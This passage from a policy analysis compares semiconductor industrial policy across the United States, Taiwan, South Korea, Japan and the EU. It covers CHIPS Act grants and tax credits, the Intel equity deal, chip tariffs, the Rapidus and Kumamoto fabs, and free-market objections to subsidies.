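It took ten months to reach the first preliminary terms and 19 months to reach the first final award. ITIF blames part of the delay on conditions unrelated to making chips, such as plans for workers' child care and encouragement to finance affordable housing. The department has since removed some of the child-care requirements.

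A harder problem for supporters is additionality. A grant pays for a cost gap only if the company would otherwise have built elsewhere or not at all. GAO lists "degree to which incentives are necessary to make the project viable" as a selection criterion for the later materials and equipment programme. It lists no separate criterion of this kind for the fab programme, which awarded nearly all the money.

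### The tax credit

For many fabs, the investment tax credit is worth more than the grant. Congress set the credit at 25% of qualifying spending in 2022 and raised it to 35% in 2025. Leddy explains in *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion* that the higher rate applies to property put into service after 2025. A company that began building a fab in 2023 can therefore claim 35% on machines it puts into service in 2026. If it owes too little tax to use the credit, it can take a cash payment instead.

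The credit is less selective than a grant because no official compares one fab with another. A company that makes mature chips for washing machines gets the same rate as one that makes accelerators, and it doesn't have to show that its fab improves national security. It doesn't have to negotiate milestones either, so it can work out what it will receive before it picks a site. But this simplicity also means that the government pays the full rate on fabs that would have been built anyway. The Commerce Department can partly correct for this through the size of its grants, and it did take each applicant's expected credit into account when it set them.

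Congress chose which industries qualify for the tax credit. Makers of chips and chipmaking equipment can claim it, but it does not cover chip design or many of the materials that fabs use. The industry association SEMI wants both added. Liu's theory gives some support for adding materials, since they are further upstream than fabs, though the rankings behind it are based on Chinese industry in 2007.

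Under current law, a company must begin construction of a fab by December 31, 2026 to claim the 35% tax credit, though it can finish years later. A company with $20 billion of qualifying spending would lose a $7 billion credit if it started one day late.

Members of both parties have proposed extending the deadline. *Crapo, Wyden Reaffirm Commitment to Extending Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit*, published by the Senate Finance Committee, reports that the committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat promised in August 2026 to work for an extension. On November 19 Cornyn and Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, introduced a bill to extend the credit by five years. According to Park (2026), in the Korean news report *Pressing with tariffs, pushing to extend the tax credit*, the bill had gone to the Finance Committee but had not passed by late November. Pat Gelsinger, a former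 chief executive of Intel, wants the credit to last until 2032. He argues that a long guarantee attracts more fabs than a high rate for a short time, because choosing a site and getting permits takes years. Michel (2026), in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, would let the credit expire and calls it a subsidy for data centres.

Supporters of extending the credit point out that companies have announced more than 160 projects and $825 billion of planned private investment since the Act. These figures show that many companies want to build in the United States, but they include plans as well as finished plants and don't measure how many companies needed the credit to build there.

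### The administration's new terms

In March 2025 President Trump asked Congress to abolish the CHIPS Act. Congress did not, and later that month Trump set up the US Investment Accelerator, an office to run the programme and negotiate "better" deals than the Biden administration had. His administration complained that taxpayers had paid too much and got nothing back. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that a federal contribution of "4% or less" of a project's value seemed "more appropriate". Only two of the 40 projects had awards of 5% or less of their value.

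Two of the largest recipients met Lutnick's standard by raising their investment plans in 2025, though TSMC had announced its increase in March, three months before Lutnick spoke. The table shows the result and the most each company could get if it claimed the full tax credit on every dollar. Micron's investment figure is the minimum that a share below 4% implies.

| Company | Grant | Planned US investment | Grant as a share | Grant plus a 35% credit, at most |
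|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | $4.7 billion | $37 billion | 12.8% | 48% |
| TSMC | About $6.6 billion | $165 billion | Just under 4% | 39% |
| Micron | $6.4 billion | Over $160 billion | Under 4% | 39% |

The real public shares will be lower than those in the last column, because some spending does not qualify, equipment put into service before 2026 received only a 25% credit, and fabs begun after 2026 will receive no credit unless Congress acts. Still, the column weakens the claim that companies carry nearly all the risk, since even with Lutnick's 4%, taxpayers could cover more than a third of the cost of building a fab.

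It also isn't clear how much the administration's pressure achieved. TSMC and Micron did not give up any grant money, and Micron got an extra $275 million. Both raised their planned investment during a boom in demand for AI chips, and a TSMC executive credited that demand for the company's decision to speed up its second Arizona fab. Samsung would have to raise its planned investment to about $119 billion, or give up about $3.3 billion of its grant, to bring the grant down to 4% of the investment. The Congressional Research Service had found no announcement of either by July 2026.

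### The Intel conversion

Intel won the programme's largest grant, $7.9 billion, in November 2024. By August 2025 it had received $2.2 billion of this and had put off opening its planned Ohio fab until 2030. The administration then proposed to turn the grant into shares.

Under the deal, the government agreed to pay the remaining $5.7 billion as soon as possible, plus $3.2 billion that Intel was due under Secure Enclave. In return for this $8.9 billion, Intel gave the government 9.9% of its shares. The government can buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel ever owns less than 51% of its foundry business. Intel's chief financial officer said the arrangement was meant to discourage the company from selling that business.

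The government also gave up most of its control over what the grant would build. The Commerce Department removed every milestone Intel had not yet met and agreed to treat Intel's six projects as complete once the company had spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs. Intel had already spent that much, so all six counted as complete as soon as the contract changed. The department no longer requires reports on the old milestones. Taxpayers now gain if Intel's shares rise, even if the fabs in the original contract never open.

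Supporters of the deal argue that taxpayers should share in the success of companies they rescue or support. GAO valued the stake at $44.6 billion on July 15, 2026, when Intel's shares closed at $102.99. The stake was then worth five times what the government paid and more than Congress provided for the whole incentives programme. Like the Big Fund's gain on CXMT, this is a paper gain during an AI boom. Supporters of a "national champion" also value the restriction on selling the foundry business, whatever the share price.

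ITIF objected before the deal was complete, arguing that new shares would dilute existing investors' holdings and make it harder or more expensive for Intel to sell shares later. It also argued that asking for a financial return defeats the purpose of a grant, which is to make an American fab as cheap as a foreign one.

The first objection looks weaker now. At $103 a share, Intel can raise a given sum by issuing about a fifth as many shares as it would have needed at the price the government paid. Nobody can say how much of the rise came from the government's support, but the stake plainly did not scare investors away. The second objection still holds. If the state gets $8.9 billion of shares for $8.9 billion of cash, it has provided capital but no subsidy, and the cost gap is as wide as before. Intel's investors gave up a tenth of the company for money that Intel had largely been awarded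 already. In return, Intel got the money sooner and no longer had to meet the milestones.

The deal may also make other companies trust future contracts less. A company that expects the government to reopen a signed award will reasonably value the next one at less than its face amount. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026), citing WIRED, reports that court documents show the Commerce Department told Intel the deal was not a negotiation. A judge is due to hear the case on December 10, 2026. Intel had warned investors in August 2025 that a court, Congress or a later administration might void the arrangement.

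### What the government had paid by 2026

GAO's August 2026 review shows that the Intel deal raised the share of the programme's awards that had been paid out. By April 2026 the Commerce Department had paid out $13.1 billion, or 42% of what it had awarded. Intel had received $7.9 billion of that, and all the other companies together had received about $5.2 billion, or 22% of their awards.

Payments are low partly by design, since companies must build before they are paid. Apart from Intel, companies had met 24 milestones, all by their due dates and about half by the earlier anticipated dates. Another 125 were in progress. Nine of these had passed their anticipated dates, but none had reached its due date. These companies were therefore meeting their contractual deadlines, though the due dates allow for considerable delay.

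By mid-July 2026, the department had raised its total to $31.7 billion in awards for 49 projects at 24 companies, plus $6.8 billion in loans to three companies. The five new companies make or process rare earths, magnets, metals and power chips. Their products may matter a great deal for defence and materials supply, but none of the new awards paid for a fab that makes accelerators or HBM.

One of these awards, to USA Rare Earth, shows how far the programme had moved from its original purpose. The company gave the government shares equal in value to its $277 million grant, so the grant, like Intel's, contained no subsidy. It also gave warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) worth about $302 million in connection with a $1.3 billion loan. The company may still benefit if it could not have raised the money privately, but that is the Chinese planners' argument about cautious investors,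 not the CHIPS Act's argument about costs.

In June 2026, twelve other companies that had negotiated preliminary terms under President Biden were still waiting for final awards, according to the Congressional Research Service. GAO's later list shows that two of them, Bosch and Powerex, have since received theirs. The other ten had been promised up to $1.3 billion in total, of which $750 million was for Wolfspeed, a maker of power chips. The government had about $3.8 billion left to award, and Congress had provided money only through fiscal year 2026, which ended in September.

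### Research money and further stakes

The administration made larger changes to the $11 billion for research. It cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion, including $7.4 billion for Natcast, a nonprofit that was to run a national centre for chip research. The Commerce Department said Natcast's creation had broken federal law. GAO estimates that the government lost at least two years of planning and $64.1 million in administrative costs by changing its approach. The government had spent only about 5% of the research money.

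Advanced packaging also lost funding. In January 2025 the department awarded $100 million each to Absolics, Applied Materials and Arizona State University to develop packaging technology. By July 2026 it had terminated one award and was considering whether to change or cancel the other two. One recipient had stopped work after the department failed to pay it for several completed milestones. GAO recommended that the department write plans for the research centre, the packaging programme and an industry advisory committee, and the department agreed.

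New research awards usually come with a government stake. The first three went to xLight ($150 million for a new light source for EUV lithography), SandboxAQ ($500 million to find chipmaking materials with AI) and I-Pulse ($250 million for chips that work in harsh environments). Hsiao (2026) reported in *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached* that five companies signed final awards worth $775 million for quantum computing in September 2026. One of them, the foundry GlobalFoundries, had said a year earlier that the government held no stake in it.

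Proposals from July 2026 have more to do with AI accelerators. They would give seven companies up to $874 million, including $300 million for GlobalFoundries to connect chips with light instead of copper, $245 million for Kepler to develop AI memory and $140 million for Multibeam's packaging equipment. Cytera (2026), in *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence*, welcomes this as a shift from copying Taiwan's foundries to easing bottlenecks in AI computing, and thinks a little public money can do more at small companies. The argument has some merit, since little of the world's leading-edge logic goes into accelerators. But $874 million is less than 3% of what the department has awarded for factories, and the proposals were letters of intent.

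Cytera also praises the proposals for avoiding permanent state ownership, but the government plans to take a non-controlling minority stake in each of the seven companies, according to TMTPost's *US to give seven technology companies $874 million in R&D funds*. It has not set a date for selling the stakes. The government continued to make final research awards into the autumn. These included up to $389 million for four companies working mainly on power chips (Evertiq, *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards*, 2026) and up to $38 million for the quantum-computing company Diraq (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq*, 2026).

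### Tariffs and investment pledges

President Trump has imposed chip tariffs under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets a president tax imports after the Commerce Department finds that they threaten national security. A 25% tariff took effect in January 2026. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reports that it covers only logic chips within certain ranges of performance and memory bandwidth, and products that contain them. The tariff therefore applies to AI accelerators but not to laptops.

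The tariff has so far worked mainly as a threat, because it exempts most of the accelerators it was meant to cover. One of its seven exceptions is for products going to American data centres. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reported that the United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026 with little effect from the tariff. At the full 25%, importers would have owed about $36 billion.

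The administration has said it may carry out the threat. Hwang (2026) explains in *'No tariffs if you make it in America'* that it planned a second, broader round of tariffs after trade talks, with relief for companies that invest in American chip production. Lutnick repeated in September that companies producing in the United States would pay no tariff and that others should expect one, but he gave no rate or date. The Commerce Department's review of the data-centre exemption was due on July 1 and had not appeared by late August. In November the administration proposed separate tariffs on countries it accuses of excess manufacturing capacity. An (2026) reports in *Chips and cars named for overproduction but left out of this tariff* that these exclude chips because Section 232 already covers them.

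Ending the exemption would put the administration's aims in conflict. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents large technology companies, estimates that it would cost the American economy $90 billion a year and lead companies to cancel, delay or move abroad about $450 billion of planned capacity. The association's members would pay the tariff, so its estimates are probably high. Even so, American fabs cannot yet replace the imports, so for now a tariff on accelerators mostly makes American data centres more expensive.

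Under a trade deal announced in January 2026, Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion in the United States, and a company building a fab there can import 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity free of Section 232 tariffs during construction. The deal uses access to the American market to encourage fab construction, as the CHIPS Act did with cash. Japan's pledge of $550 billion, made in 2025, covers many industries and lets the US president, rather than companies, select the projects. Such pledges can include investments that companies had already planned, so the totals are a poor guide to how many extra fabs will result.

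Gelsinger argues that tariffs and the tax credit are both needed, because a tariff gives a company a reason to build in the United States and the credit makes the fab affordable. In late November 2026, a company planning to start building a fab in 2027 could count on neither. The credit was about to close to new projects, and the government had not decided whether to impose a tariff on the accelerators that would compete with the fab's output.

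## Shared investment in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Supporters of shared investment want the state to invest in chipmaking alongside private firms, pay for institutions that many firms use, and make its support depend on results. Unlike Chinese planners, they want companies with their own money at stake to make the commercial decisions. They also think the CHIPS Act's original approach was too narrow, because subsidizing one fab does little to train the engineers or build the laboratories that the next fab will need.

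The argument for shared institutions is that know-how leaks between companies, and a public laboratory can train engineers for the whole industry, whichever company they later work for.

The argument for attaching conditions to subsidies draws heavily on South Korea's experience. In *Asia's Next Giant* (1989), the economist Alice Amsden argued that the South Korean government got good value from its subsidies because it tied them to performance, especially exports. Robert Wade, who studied Taiwan in *Governing the Market* (1990), distinguished between leading the market and following it. A government leads when it gets firms to make investments they would otherwise refuse, and follows when it helps with investments they would have made anyway. Leading adds more investment than following, but it can also lose far more money.

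### Taiwan: ITRI and the founding of TSMC

Taiwan's government set up the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) in 1973. Three years later, ITRI licensed an ageing chipmaking process from the American company RCA and sent engineers to RCA's plants to learn it. The engineers returned to run a pilot plant, and in 1980 ITRI spun off UMC to make chips commercially. The government opened a science park at Hsinchu the same year, close to ITRI and two universities. It offered serviced land and tax breaks to firms that moved in.

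TSMC grew out of a later ITRI project. Morris Chang, a former Texas Instruments executive who took over ITRI in 1985, proposed a company that would only manufacture other firms' designs. When TSMC started in 1987, a government development fund provided 48.3% of the capital. Philips, the Dutch electronics company, took 27.5% and supplied technology. Taiwanese investors provided the rest, some only after officials pressed them. TSMC began with ITRI's staff and a plant leased from the institute.

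Supporters of state direction see this as their strongest example. The government had paid for the technology and the training for over a decade, and it became the largest shareholder when private investors were reluctant to invest. By Wade's definition, the government was leading the market.

Supporters of markets point out that the idea of a pure foundry came from an executive with long experience of the industry, and that professional managers ran the company. TSMC had no protected home market, since most of its customers were foreign chip designers who could go elsewhere if its chips were late or faulty. The state later sold most of its shares, and its fund now holds about 6% of the company.

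State money explains why TSMC existed at all, while foreign customers do more to explain why it became good. Neither explains why TSMC succeeded when other ventures did not. In 1994 ITRI's technology went into another spin-off, Vanguard International Semiconductor, which made DRAM and relied on a similar mix of public research and private capital. Vanguard lost money and eventually left memory for foundry work.

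Taiwan mostly follows the market today. Since 2023, large companies that do a lot of research have been able to claim tax credits worth 25% of their research spending and 5% of their spending on machines for advanced processes. The two credits together cannot exceed half of a company's income tax for the year, and the scheme runs to 2029. TSMC also needs official permission for what it builds abroad.

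### South Korea: tax credits and public loans

South Korea has a much larger tax credit for plants. A law of February 2025, often called the K-Chips Act, raised the credit from 15% to 20% for large and medium-sized chip companies and from 25% to 30% for small ones, according to Asia Business Daily's *'5%p Increase in Tax Credit for Semiconductor Companies' K-Chips Act Passed* (2025). The law also extended the separate credit for chip research to the end of 2031.

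At the basic rates, a large company that buys $15 billion of machines for a leading-edge fab would get a credit of $750 million in Taiwan, $3 billion in South Korea and $5.25 billion in the United States, before any caps or bonuses. Taiwan makes most of the world's leading-edge chips but has the smallest of the three credits. A country with a dense chip industry has less need to pay companies to build there, so Taiwan's small credit doesn't show that credits are useless.

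As with the American credit, officials do not pick the projects. The government also sets no output target in return, so the terms are much looser than the export conditions that Amsden described. Bloomberg Law's *South Korea Assembly Considers Bill to Partially Amend Special Tax Measures Act* (2025) describes a bill that would attach more conditions. The National Assembly took up the bill in October 2025. It would give a credit for producing and selling designated goods in South Korea if a set share of the parts, materials and equipment came from domestic suppliers.

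Public lending gives the South Korean government more influence. In 2024 it announced 17 trillion won of low-interest loans for chip companies through the state-owned Korea Development Bank. In December 2025 it launched a 150 trillion won National Growth Fund for AI, chips and other strategic industries, with half due to come from state-guaranteed bonds and half from private sources. The subsidy in the 2024 loans is much smaller than the amount lent. If the loans saved borrowers two percentage points of interest, a hypothetical figure, the subsidy would be worth 340 billion won a year.

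South Korea's National Assembly passed its newest chip legislation, the Semiconductor Special Act, on January 29, 2026, by 199 votes to none, with seven abstentions. According to Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Special Act Passes National Assembly* (2026), the act gives the government a legal basis for supporting the power lines, water supply and roads that serve chip clusters, and sets special rules for permits. It also creates a presidential committee on the industry's competitiveness and a special budget account that lasts until 2036. Legislators left out the most disputed proposal, an exemption from the 52-hour working week.

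This act fits the argument for shared institutions better than South Korea's other measures do. Several fabs and their suppliers can use one power line or water main, which no single supplier could pay for. The government also risks less than it would by buying shares in a chipmaker, because another company can use the infrastructure if the first one leaves. But if no company comes, taxpayers will have paid for infrastructure that nobody uses.

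### Japan: Kumamoto

Japan is paying an established foundry to build fabs in Kumamoto, on the southern island of Kyushu. It is also funding an attempt to create a new leading-edge foundry, Rapidus, on the northern island of Hokkaido.

The Kumamoto fabs belong to Japan Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing (JASM), in which TSMC holds a majority stake and Sony, Denso and Toyota hold minority stakes. The Japanese partners are also potential customers, since Sony makes image sensors and the other two need chips for cars. NEDO's *Specified Semiconductor Funding Program*, an outline by the agency that runs the subsidies, caps each subsidy at half of a project's cost and sets the total budget at ¥2.17 trillion.

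| | First fab | Second fab |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | Up to ¥476 billion | Up to ¥732 billion |
| Products | Mature and mid-range logic for cars, sensors and other uses | 3-nanometre logic, under the revised plan |
| Status in late 2026 | In production | Due online in 2028 |

The figure for the first fab comes from The Japan Times (2022), and the figure for the second comes from Focus Taiwan. The two figures total about ¥1.2 trillion, or roughly 40% of the original investment of just over $20 billion.

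The government attached conditions to the money for the second fab. DIGITIMES reports that the fab must stay in production for more than ten years after mass production begins. JASM must also buy half of its silicon wafers from Japanese manufacturers, and more than half of its other parts and materials from companies set up in Japan. A foreign supplier of parts or materials can qualify by opening a Japanese subsidiary, which would expand Japan's supplier network even if the supplier's technology stayed foreign-owned.

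TSMC has since changed its plans for the second fab, which the partners had intended to open by the end of 2027 with an older process. In February 2026 TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, told Japan's prime minister that the fab would make 3-nanometre chips, the first made in Japan. The government said it would consider further aid, according to Jiji Press' *TSMC to Mass-Produce 3-Nanometer Chips in Kumamoto* (2026). Taiwan's economics ministry approved the change in March. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan government approves TSMC's 3nm upgrade for second Japan fab* (2026) gives the planned capacity as 15,000 wafers a month.

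The new process is good enough for AI accelerators, so the change makes Kumamoto much more relevant to AI. But 15,000 wafers is only about 1% of the monthly advanced-logic capacity the OECD counted in Taiwan. The decision also shows how little control the Japanese government has. TSMC proposed the change, Taiwan's government had to approve it, and Japan may pay more for it. In return, Japan gets a fab from a company that already knows how to make the chips. The first Kumamoto fab opened less than two years after construction began.

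### Japan: Rapidus

Rapidus has no such record. Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, founded it in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips with technology licensed from IBM. No Japanese company had made logic chips nearly that advanced. Ryosei Akazawa, the industry minister, called the project "a national endeavor that cannot afford to fail", according to *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2025) from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI).

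The Japanese state has provided nearly all of Rapidus' money. Its support since fiscal 2022 reached up to ¥2.454 trillion in April 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Rapidus 631.5 B. Yen in Additional Aid* (2026). This figure appears to include ¥100 billion of shares that the government bought in February. The government bought another ¥150 billion in June, which brings the total to about ¥2.6 trillion, or some $17 billion. In the February share sale, 32 companies invested a total of ¥167.6 billion (Jiji Press' *Rapidus Gets 267.6 B. Yen in Public, Private Funds* (2026)), about 6% of the combined state and private funding.

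In October METI disclosed a plan to buy another ¥400 billion of Rapidus shares by fiscal 2029, as Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026) reports. The purchases are meant to strengthen the company's balance sheet so that commercial banks will lend to it. METI was also weighing ¥300 billion of other aid for fiscal 2027. Together, these would bring public support to about ¥3.3 trillion. Rapidus's whole plan, which includes a later generation of chips, needs more than ¥7 trillion, according to TrendForce.

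#### The state's votes and the company's milestones

The terms are meant to combine state money with private management. The government has supplied about 60% of the share capital but normally limits itself to 11.5% of the votes, just enough to make it the largest voting shareholder. The Industrial Structure Council (2025), which advises METI, recommended this limit so that the company could decide quickly and politics would not put off customers and lenders.

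The government's share of the votes in Rapidus can rise to up to 60% if the company gets into serious trouble, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Invests More in Chipmaker Rapidus* (2026). The triggers include likely insolvency, the long-term absence of a key executive, and false accounts, but the government must first discuss improvements with the company. The government also holds a "golden share", which lets it veto decisions such as a merger, a takeover or a transfer of core technology. It pays the same price per share as private investors, so the purchases contain a subsidy only if private investors are overpaying too.

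The council also set milestones and told the government to review progress at least every three months. Before releasing each round of support, officials must check that the plan still makes sense and that Rapidus still needs the money.

| Due date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| Second half of fiscal 2026 | Release of the design kit that customers need to design 2-nanometre chips |
| Second half of fiscal 2027 | Start of 2-nanometre mass production |
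| First half of fiscal 2028 | Start of mass production in advanced packaging |
| About fiscal 2029 | Positive cash flow from operations |
| About fiscal 2031 | Positive cash flow after investment, and a stock-market listing |

Japan's fiscal year begins in April, so mass production is due between October 2027 and March 2028.

The council tested the plan against falling prices, lost customers, higher costs and delays in raising yield. It concluded that Rapidus could still reach its financial goals in these cases if the public and private sectors together provided the extra cash needed. The conclusion depends largely on that condition, since a company with unlimited access to new capital can survive almost any delay.

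#### Customers and delays

METI forecasts in its outline of the Rapidus plan that world supply of 2-nanometre chips will fall 10 to 30% short of demand in fiscal 2030. Rapidus is betting that designers will want an alternative to TSMC, and that it can attract them by processing wafers one at a time and delivering prototypes quickly. By April 2026 it was in talks with more than 60 companies and had reached rough price estimates with about 10 (METI's progress report on Rapidus, 2026). But in July it still had no committed customer for volume production (James, 2026, *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*).

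*Japan's 2nm Is in Doubt* (2026), on the Chinese financial site JRJ, relays a November Bloomberg report that Rapidus had not yet produced working SRAM, the small, fast memory inside a processor. Rapidus had needed to do so by the summer. An SRAM cell combines several transistors that must match closely, so a company can make good single transistors, as Rapidus has, and still fail to make the cell. In *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, Shilov (2026) thinks the problem puts mass production in 2027 at risk.

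On December 3 Nikkei Asia reported that full-scale output of Rapidus's AI chips would slip to fiscal 2028 or later. Faisal (2026), in *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*, explains that the company had planned to release two design kits in fiscal 2026, one for standard chips used in cars and robots and one for faster chips used in AI data centres. It now expects to release the standard kit in early 2027 and the other around 2028. Standard chips will still go into production on the original date, probably in small volumes.

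Rapidus can therefore say that it is meeting its milestones, which mention only a design kit and 2-nanometre production. Under METI's outline, however, the company was to seek orders for AI data-centre chips first and move to chips for cars and robots later. The new schedule reverses that sequence and delays the chips most likely to bring large orders. Nikkei reported that this may also make the cash-flow and listing targets harder to reach.

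### The European Union: approval case by case

The European Union has no large fund of its own for fabs. National governments pay, but EU law bars them from giving companies aid that distorts competition unless the European Commission approves it. A company agrees on a project with a government, which then asks the Commission for approval. Under the Chips Act of 2023, the plant should be the first of its kind in the EU. The Commission also asks whether the company would build the plant without aid, and limits the aid to the project's funding gap. On paper, this is a stricter test of whether aid is needed than the American grant programme's, though officials still have to rely largely on the company's own forecasts to judge what it would have done without aid.

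In August 2024, the European Commission approved €5 billion of German aid for a fab in Dresden that will cost more than €10 billion. TSMC owns 70% of the venture, and Bosch, Infineon and NXP own 10% each. In return, the venture agreed to share unexpectedly high profits with Germany and to give priority to certain European orders in a supply crisis. The fab will make chips mainly for cars and industry, on processes too old for leading AI accelerators.

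By November 17, 2026, the European Commission had approved more than 20 such decisions, covering over €33 billion of public and private investment, according to its *Commission marks more than 20 investments to boost semiconductor supply*. The average is about €1.6 billion per decision, far less than a leading-edge fab costs. The projects range from materials and wafers to power electronics and packaging. In June the Commission had put investment "committed" to production facilities under the same part of the Act at €52 billion. The November count covers only approved aid decisions, so the June figure probably included projects that had not yet been approved.

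#### The 20% target and Magdeburg

The EU aimed to produce 20% of the world's chips by value in 2030, about double its share when it set the target. In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors found that the EU was very unlikely to meet this target, citing the Commission's own forecast of 11.7%, up from 9.8% in 2022. The auditors also noted that the Commission controlled only about 5% of the roughly €86 billion expected under the Chips Act. National governments and companies controlled the rest, so no single body could deliver the target.

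The Commission's 2026 figure of "less than 10%" for the EU's share covers only the revenue of companies headquartered in the EU. A fab that TSMC controls in Dresden therefore adds nothing to that share, even though its chips would be available to European carmakers during a blockade of Taiwan.

Intel's plan for Magdeburg, in eastern Germany, would have done more than any other project to bring leading-edge production to the EU. The company announced the site in 2022, and in 2023 Germany agreed to provide €9.9 billion towards two fabs costing about €30 billion. That €30 billion is almost as much as the total investment in all the projects the Commission had approved by November 2026. After heavy losses, Intel postponed the project in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025. Germany had not yet paid the subsidy, but it had lost three years in which it might have sought another company.

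#### The second Chips Act

The European Commission proposed a replacement law in June 2026. The Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) states that the EU still depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for chips below 5 nanometres, including AI chips. The proposal sets no new market-share target and keeps most of the existing instruments, according to Science|Business.

The largest change is a set of "strategic projects" worth several billion euros each, funded by the EU, several member states and private investors. The highest-priority project is a plant that would combine leading-edge fabrication with advanced packaging, which the EU has never had in one place. Pilot production could start between 2030 and 2033. By then, Kumamoto's second fab should have been running for at least two years.

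The proposal also clarifies that materials, chipmaking equipment, circuit boards and packaging can qualify as first-of-a-kind projects. This suits the EU better than the old focus on fabs, since European companies already make equipment that nobody else can. Other measures would create customers. Public buyers could consider security of supply as well as price when buying systems for critical services, and new European data centres are supposed to bring orders for AI chips. These measures would be much weaker than China's pressure on buyers, and the proposal doesn't oblige data centres to choose European accelerators. Bits&amp;Chips' *EU Chips Act 2.0 draft drops front-end manufacturing priority* (2026) notes that the draft is the basis for negotiations with member states and the European Parliament, so its terms can still change.

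### Choices, losses and missed targets

| | Who chooses the project | Who bears a loss | What happens after a missed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's tax credit | Company | Company | No output target; lower spending earns less credit |
| South Korea's credits and loans | Company | Company, and the state bank if a loan fails | No output target for the credit; loans still fall due |
| Kumamoto | Company, subject to ministry approval | Company and taxpayers, at about 60 to 40 | Company risks its subsidy if it breaks the conditions |
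| Rapidus | Government and company together | Mostly taxpayers | Government can change the plan, withhold aid or take more votes |
| European Union | Company and national government, subject to Commission approval | Company and national taxpayers | Depends on the contract; Germany paid Intel nothing for Magdeburg |

The Magdeburg and Rapidus projects have opposite weaknesses. Germany relied on a company that could withdraw, and its promise of €9.9 billion did not keep Intel in Magdeburg after Intel's finances deteriorated. Japan can keep Rapidus going for as long as its parliament approves the funding, but Rapidus has few private investors with enough at stake to stop it.

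Japan's terms are the most detailed of the five, with quarterly reviews and rights that expand in a crisis. But withholding money would probably put Rapidus out of business, and the minister says it must not fail. METI disclosed its plan for another ¥400 billion about two months after the summer deadline for working SRAM. Akazawa said the same month that the government was ready to support Rapidus until it could support itself financially. The ministry has requested ¥150 billion of the new money in the fiscal 2027 budget. Under the council's rules, the ministry must check the company's progress again before it pays.

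## The case for leaving investment to firms

Free-market critics want very little industrial policy for AI hardware. They think a country gets better chip capacity for less money when companies choose their own projects and pay the full cost. They argue that officials know less than companies about technology and demand, that subsidies go to plants companies would have built anyway, that public money attracts lobbyists and comes with unrelated conditions, and that the AI boom already rewards anyone who adds capacity.

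The critics disagree about how far to take this argument. Adam Michel and Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute want to end the subsidies. In *Why the CHIPS Act Fell Short of Its Strategic Promise*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Pollard and Brown (2026) accept that reviving American chipmaking is "critical for U.S. national security" and object mainly to the Act's methods.

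### What officials can know

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among many people, and that prices bring it together in a way no planning office can. Pollard and Brown apply this to chips by quoting the Competitive Enterprise Institute, another free-market group, which argues that without profits, losses and prices, officials are "left in the dark about which projects are worthy of investment".

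The CHIPS Act offers some support for leaving investment to firms. Officials awarded nearly three times as much for leading-edge logic as for leading-edge memory, and memory then limited the supply of accelerators more than logic did. Their largest grant went to Intel, which delayed its Ohio fab until 2030. But Intel's managers had chosen the Ohio site before the Act passed, and the memory makers didn't foresee the shortage either. The critics' argument depends on officials making worse investment decisions than companies, and it is easy to find cases where both were wrong.

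Academic work on the question is divided. In *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan* (1996), Richard Beason and David Weinstein found that the Japanese government gave more help to slow-growing industries between 1955 and 1990, and they saw no sign that the help raised productivity. Liu's study of China suggests that officials there favoured roughly the right sectors. Both findings could be true, but neither shows whether officials can pick the right company within a sector, which is harder.

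In any case, this premise does little damage to an investment tax credit, because no official judges the projects.

### Plants that companies had already planned

A tax credit that anyone can claim is more open to the objection that it pays for investment firms would have made anyway. In July 2022, just before Congress passed the CHIPS Act, House Ways and Means Republicans (2022) listed four large fabs that companies had already announced in the United States. TSMC planned to spend $12 billion in Arizona, Samsung $17 billion in Texas, and Intel $20 billion in each of Arizona and Ohio. The Republicans called the credit an "unjustified windfall for companies with projects already underway".

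The Republicans' list is weaker evidence than it looks. The Patriot Post column *What to Expect From Washington's Latest Industrial Policy* (2022), which also opposed the subsidies, notes that Congress had by then been negotiating the bill for two years. All four announcements on the list date from those two years, so the companies may have been counting on help. They were also only announcements, and the list gave late 2025 as the planned completion date for the Ohio fab.

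Congress's decision to raise the credit in 2025 is a clearer example of a windfall. Micron had valued the original 25% credit at about $11.3 billion for the first phase of its project in Clay, New York. At 35%, the credit could be worth about $16 billion, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Trump's Big Bill Boosts Micron's Tax Break for Chip Plants*. Taxpayers would pay about $4.7 billion more for fabs that Micron was already planning to build with the smaller credit. The extra money might have made Micron less likely to delay them, but it is a lot to pay for that benefit.

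Pollard and Brown see a similar problem with grants. GlobalFoundries was awarded a grant of up to $1.5 billion in 2024, met its first two milestones in 2025 and announced $500 million of share buybacks in 2026. The Act bars companies from spending the grant itself on buybacks, but a grant frees up other money that can fund them. The buyback suggests that GlobalFoundries had cash to spare. It doesn't show whether the company would have expanded its New York and Vermont plants without the grant. If it wouldn't have, the grant produced the expansion it was meant to fund.

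The industry replies that companies will build elsewhere. SEMI (2026) warns that letting the credit expire threatens billions of dollars of planned American investment, though its members are among the companies that claim the credit. In testimony to Congress, Ramzanali, who supports the incentives, points out that the United States made none of the world's most advanced logic chips before the Act. By the end of the Biden administration, it was on track for 28% of world capacity by 2032. That figure is a forecast, and AI demand also rose sharply over the same years.

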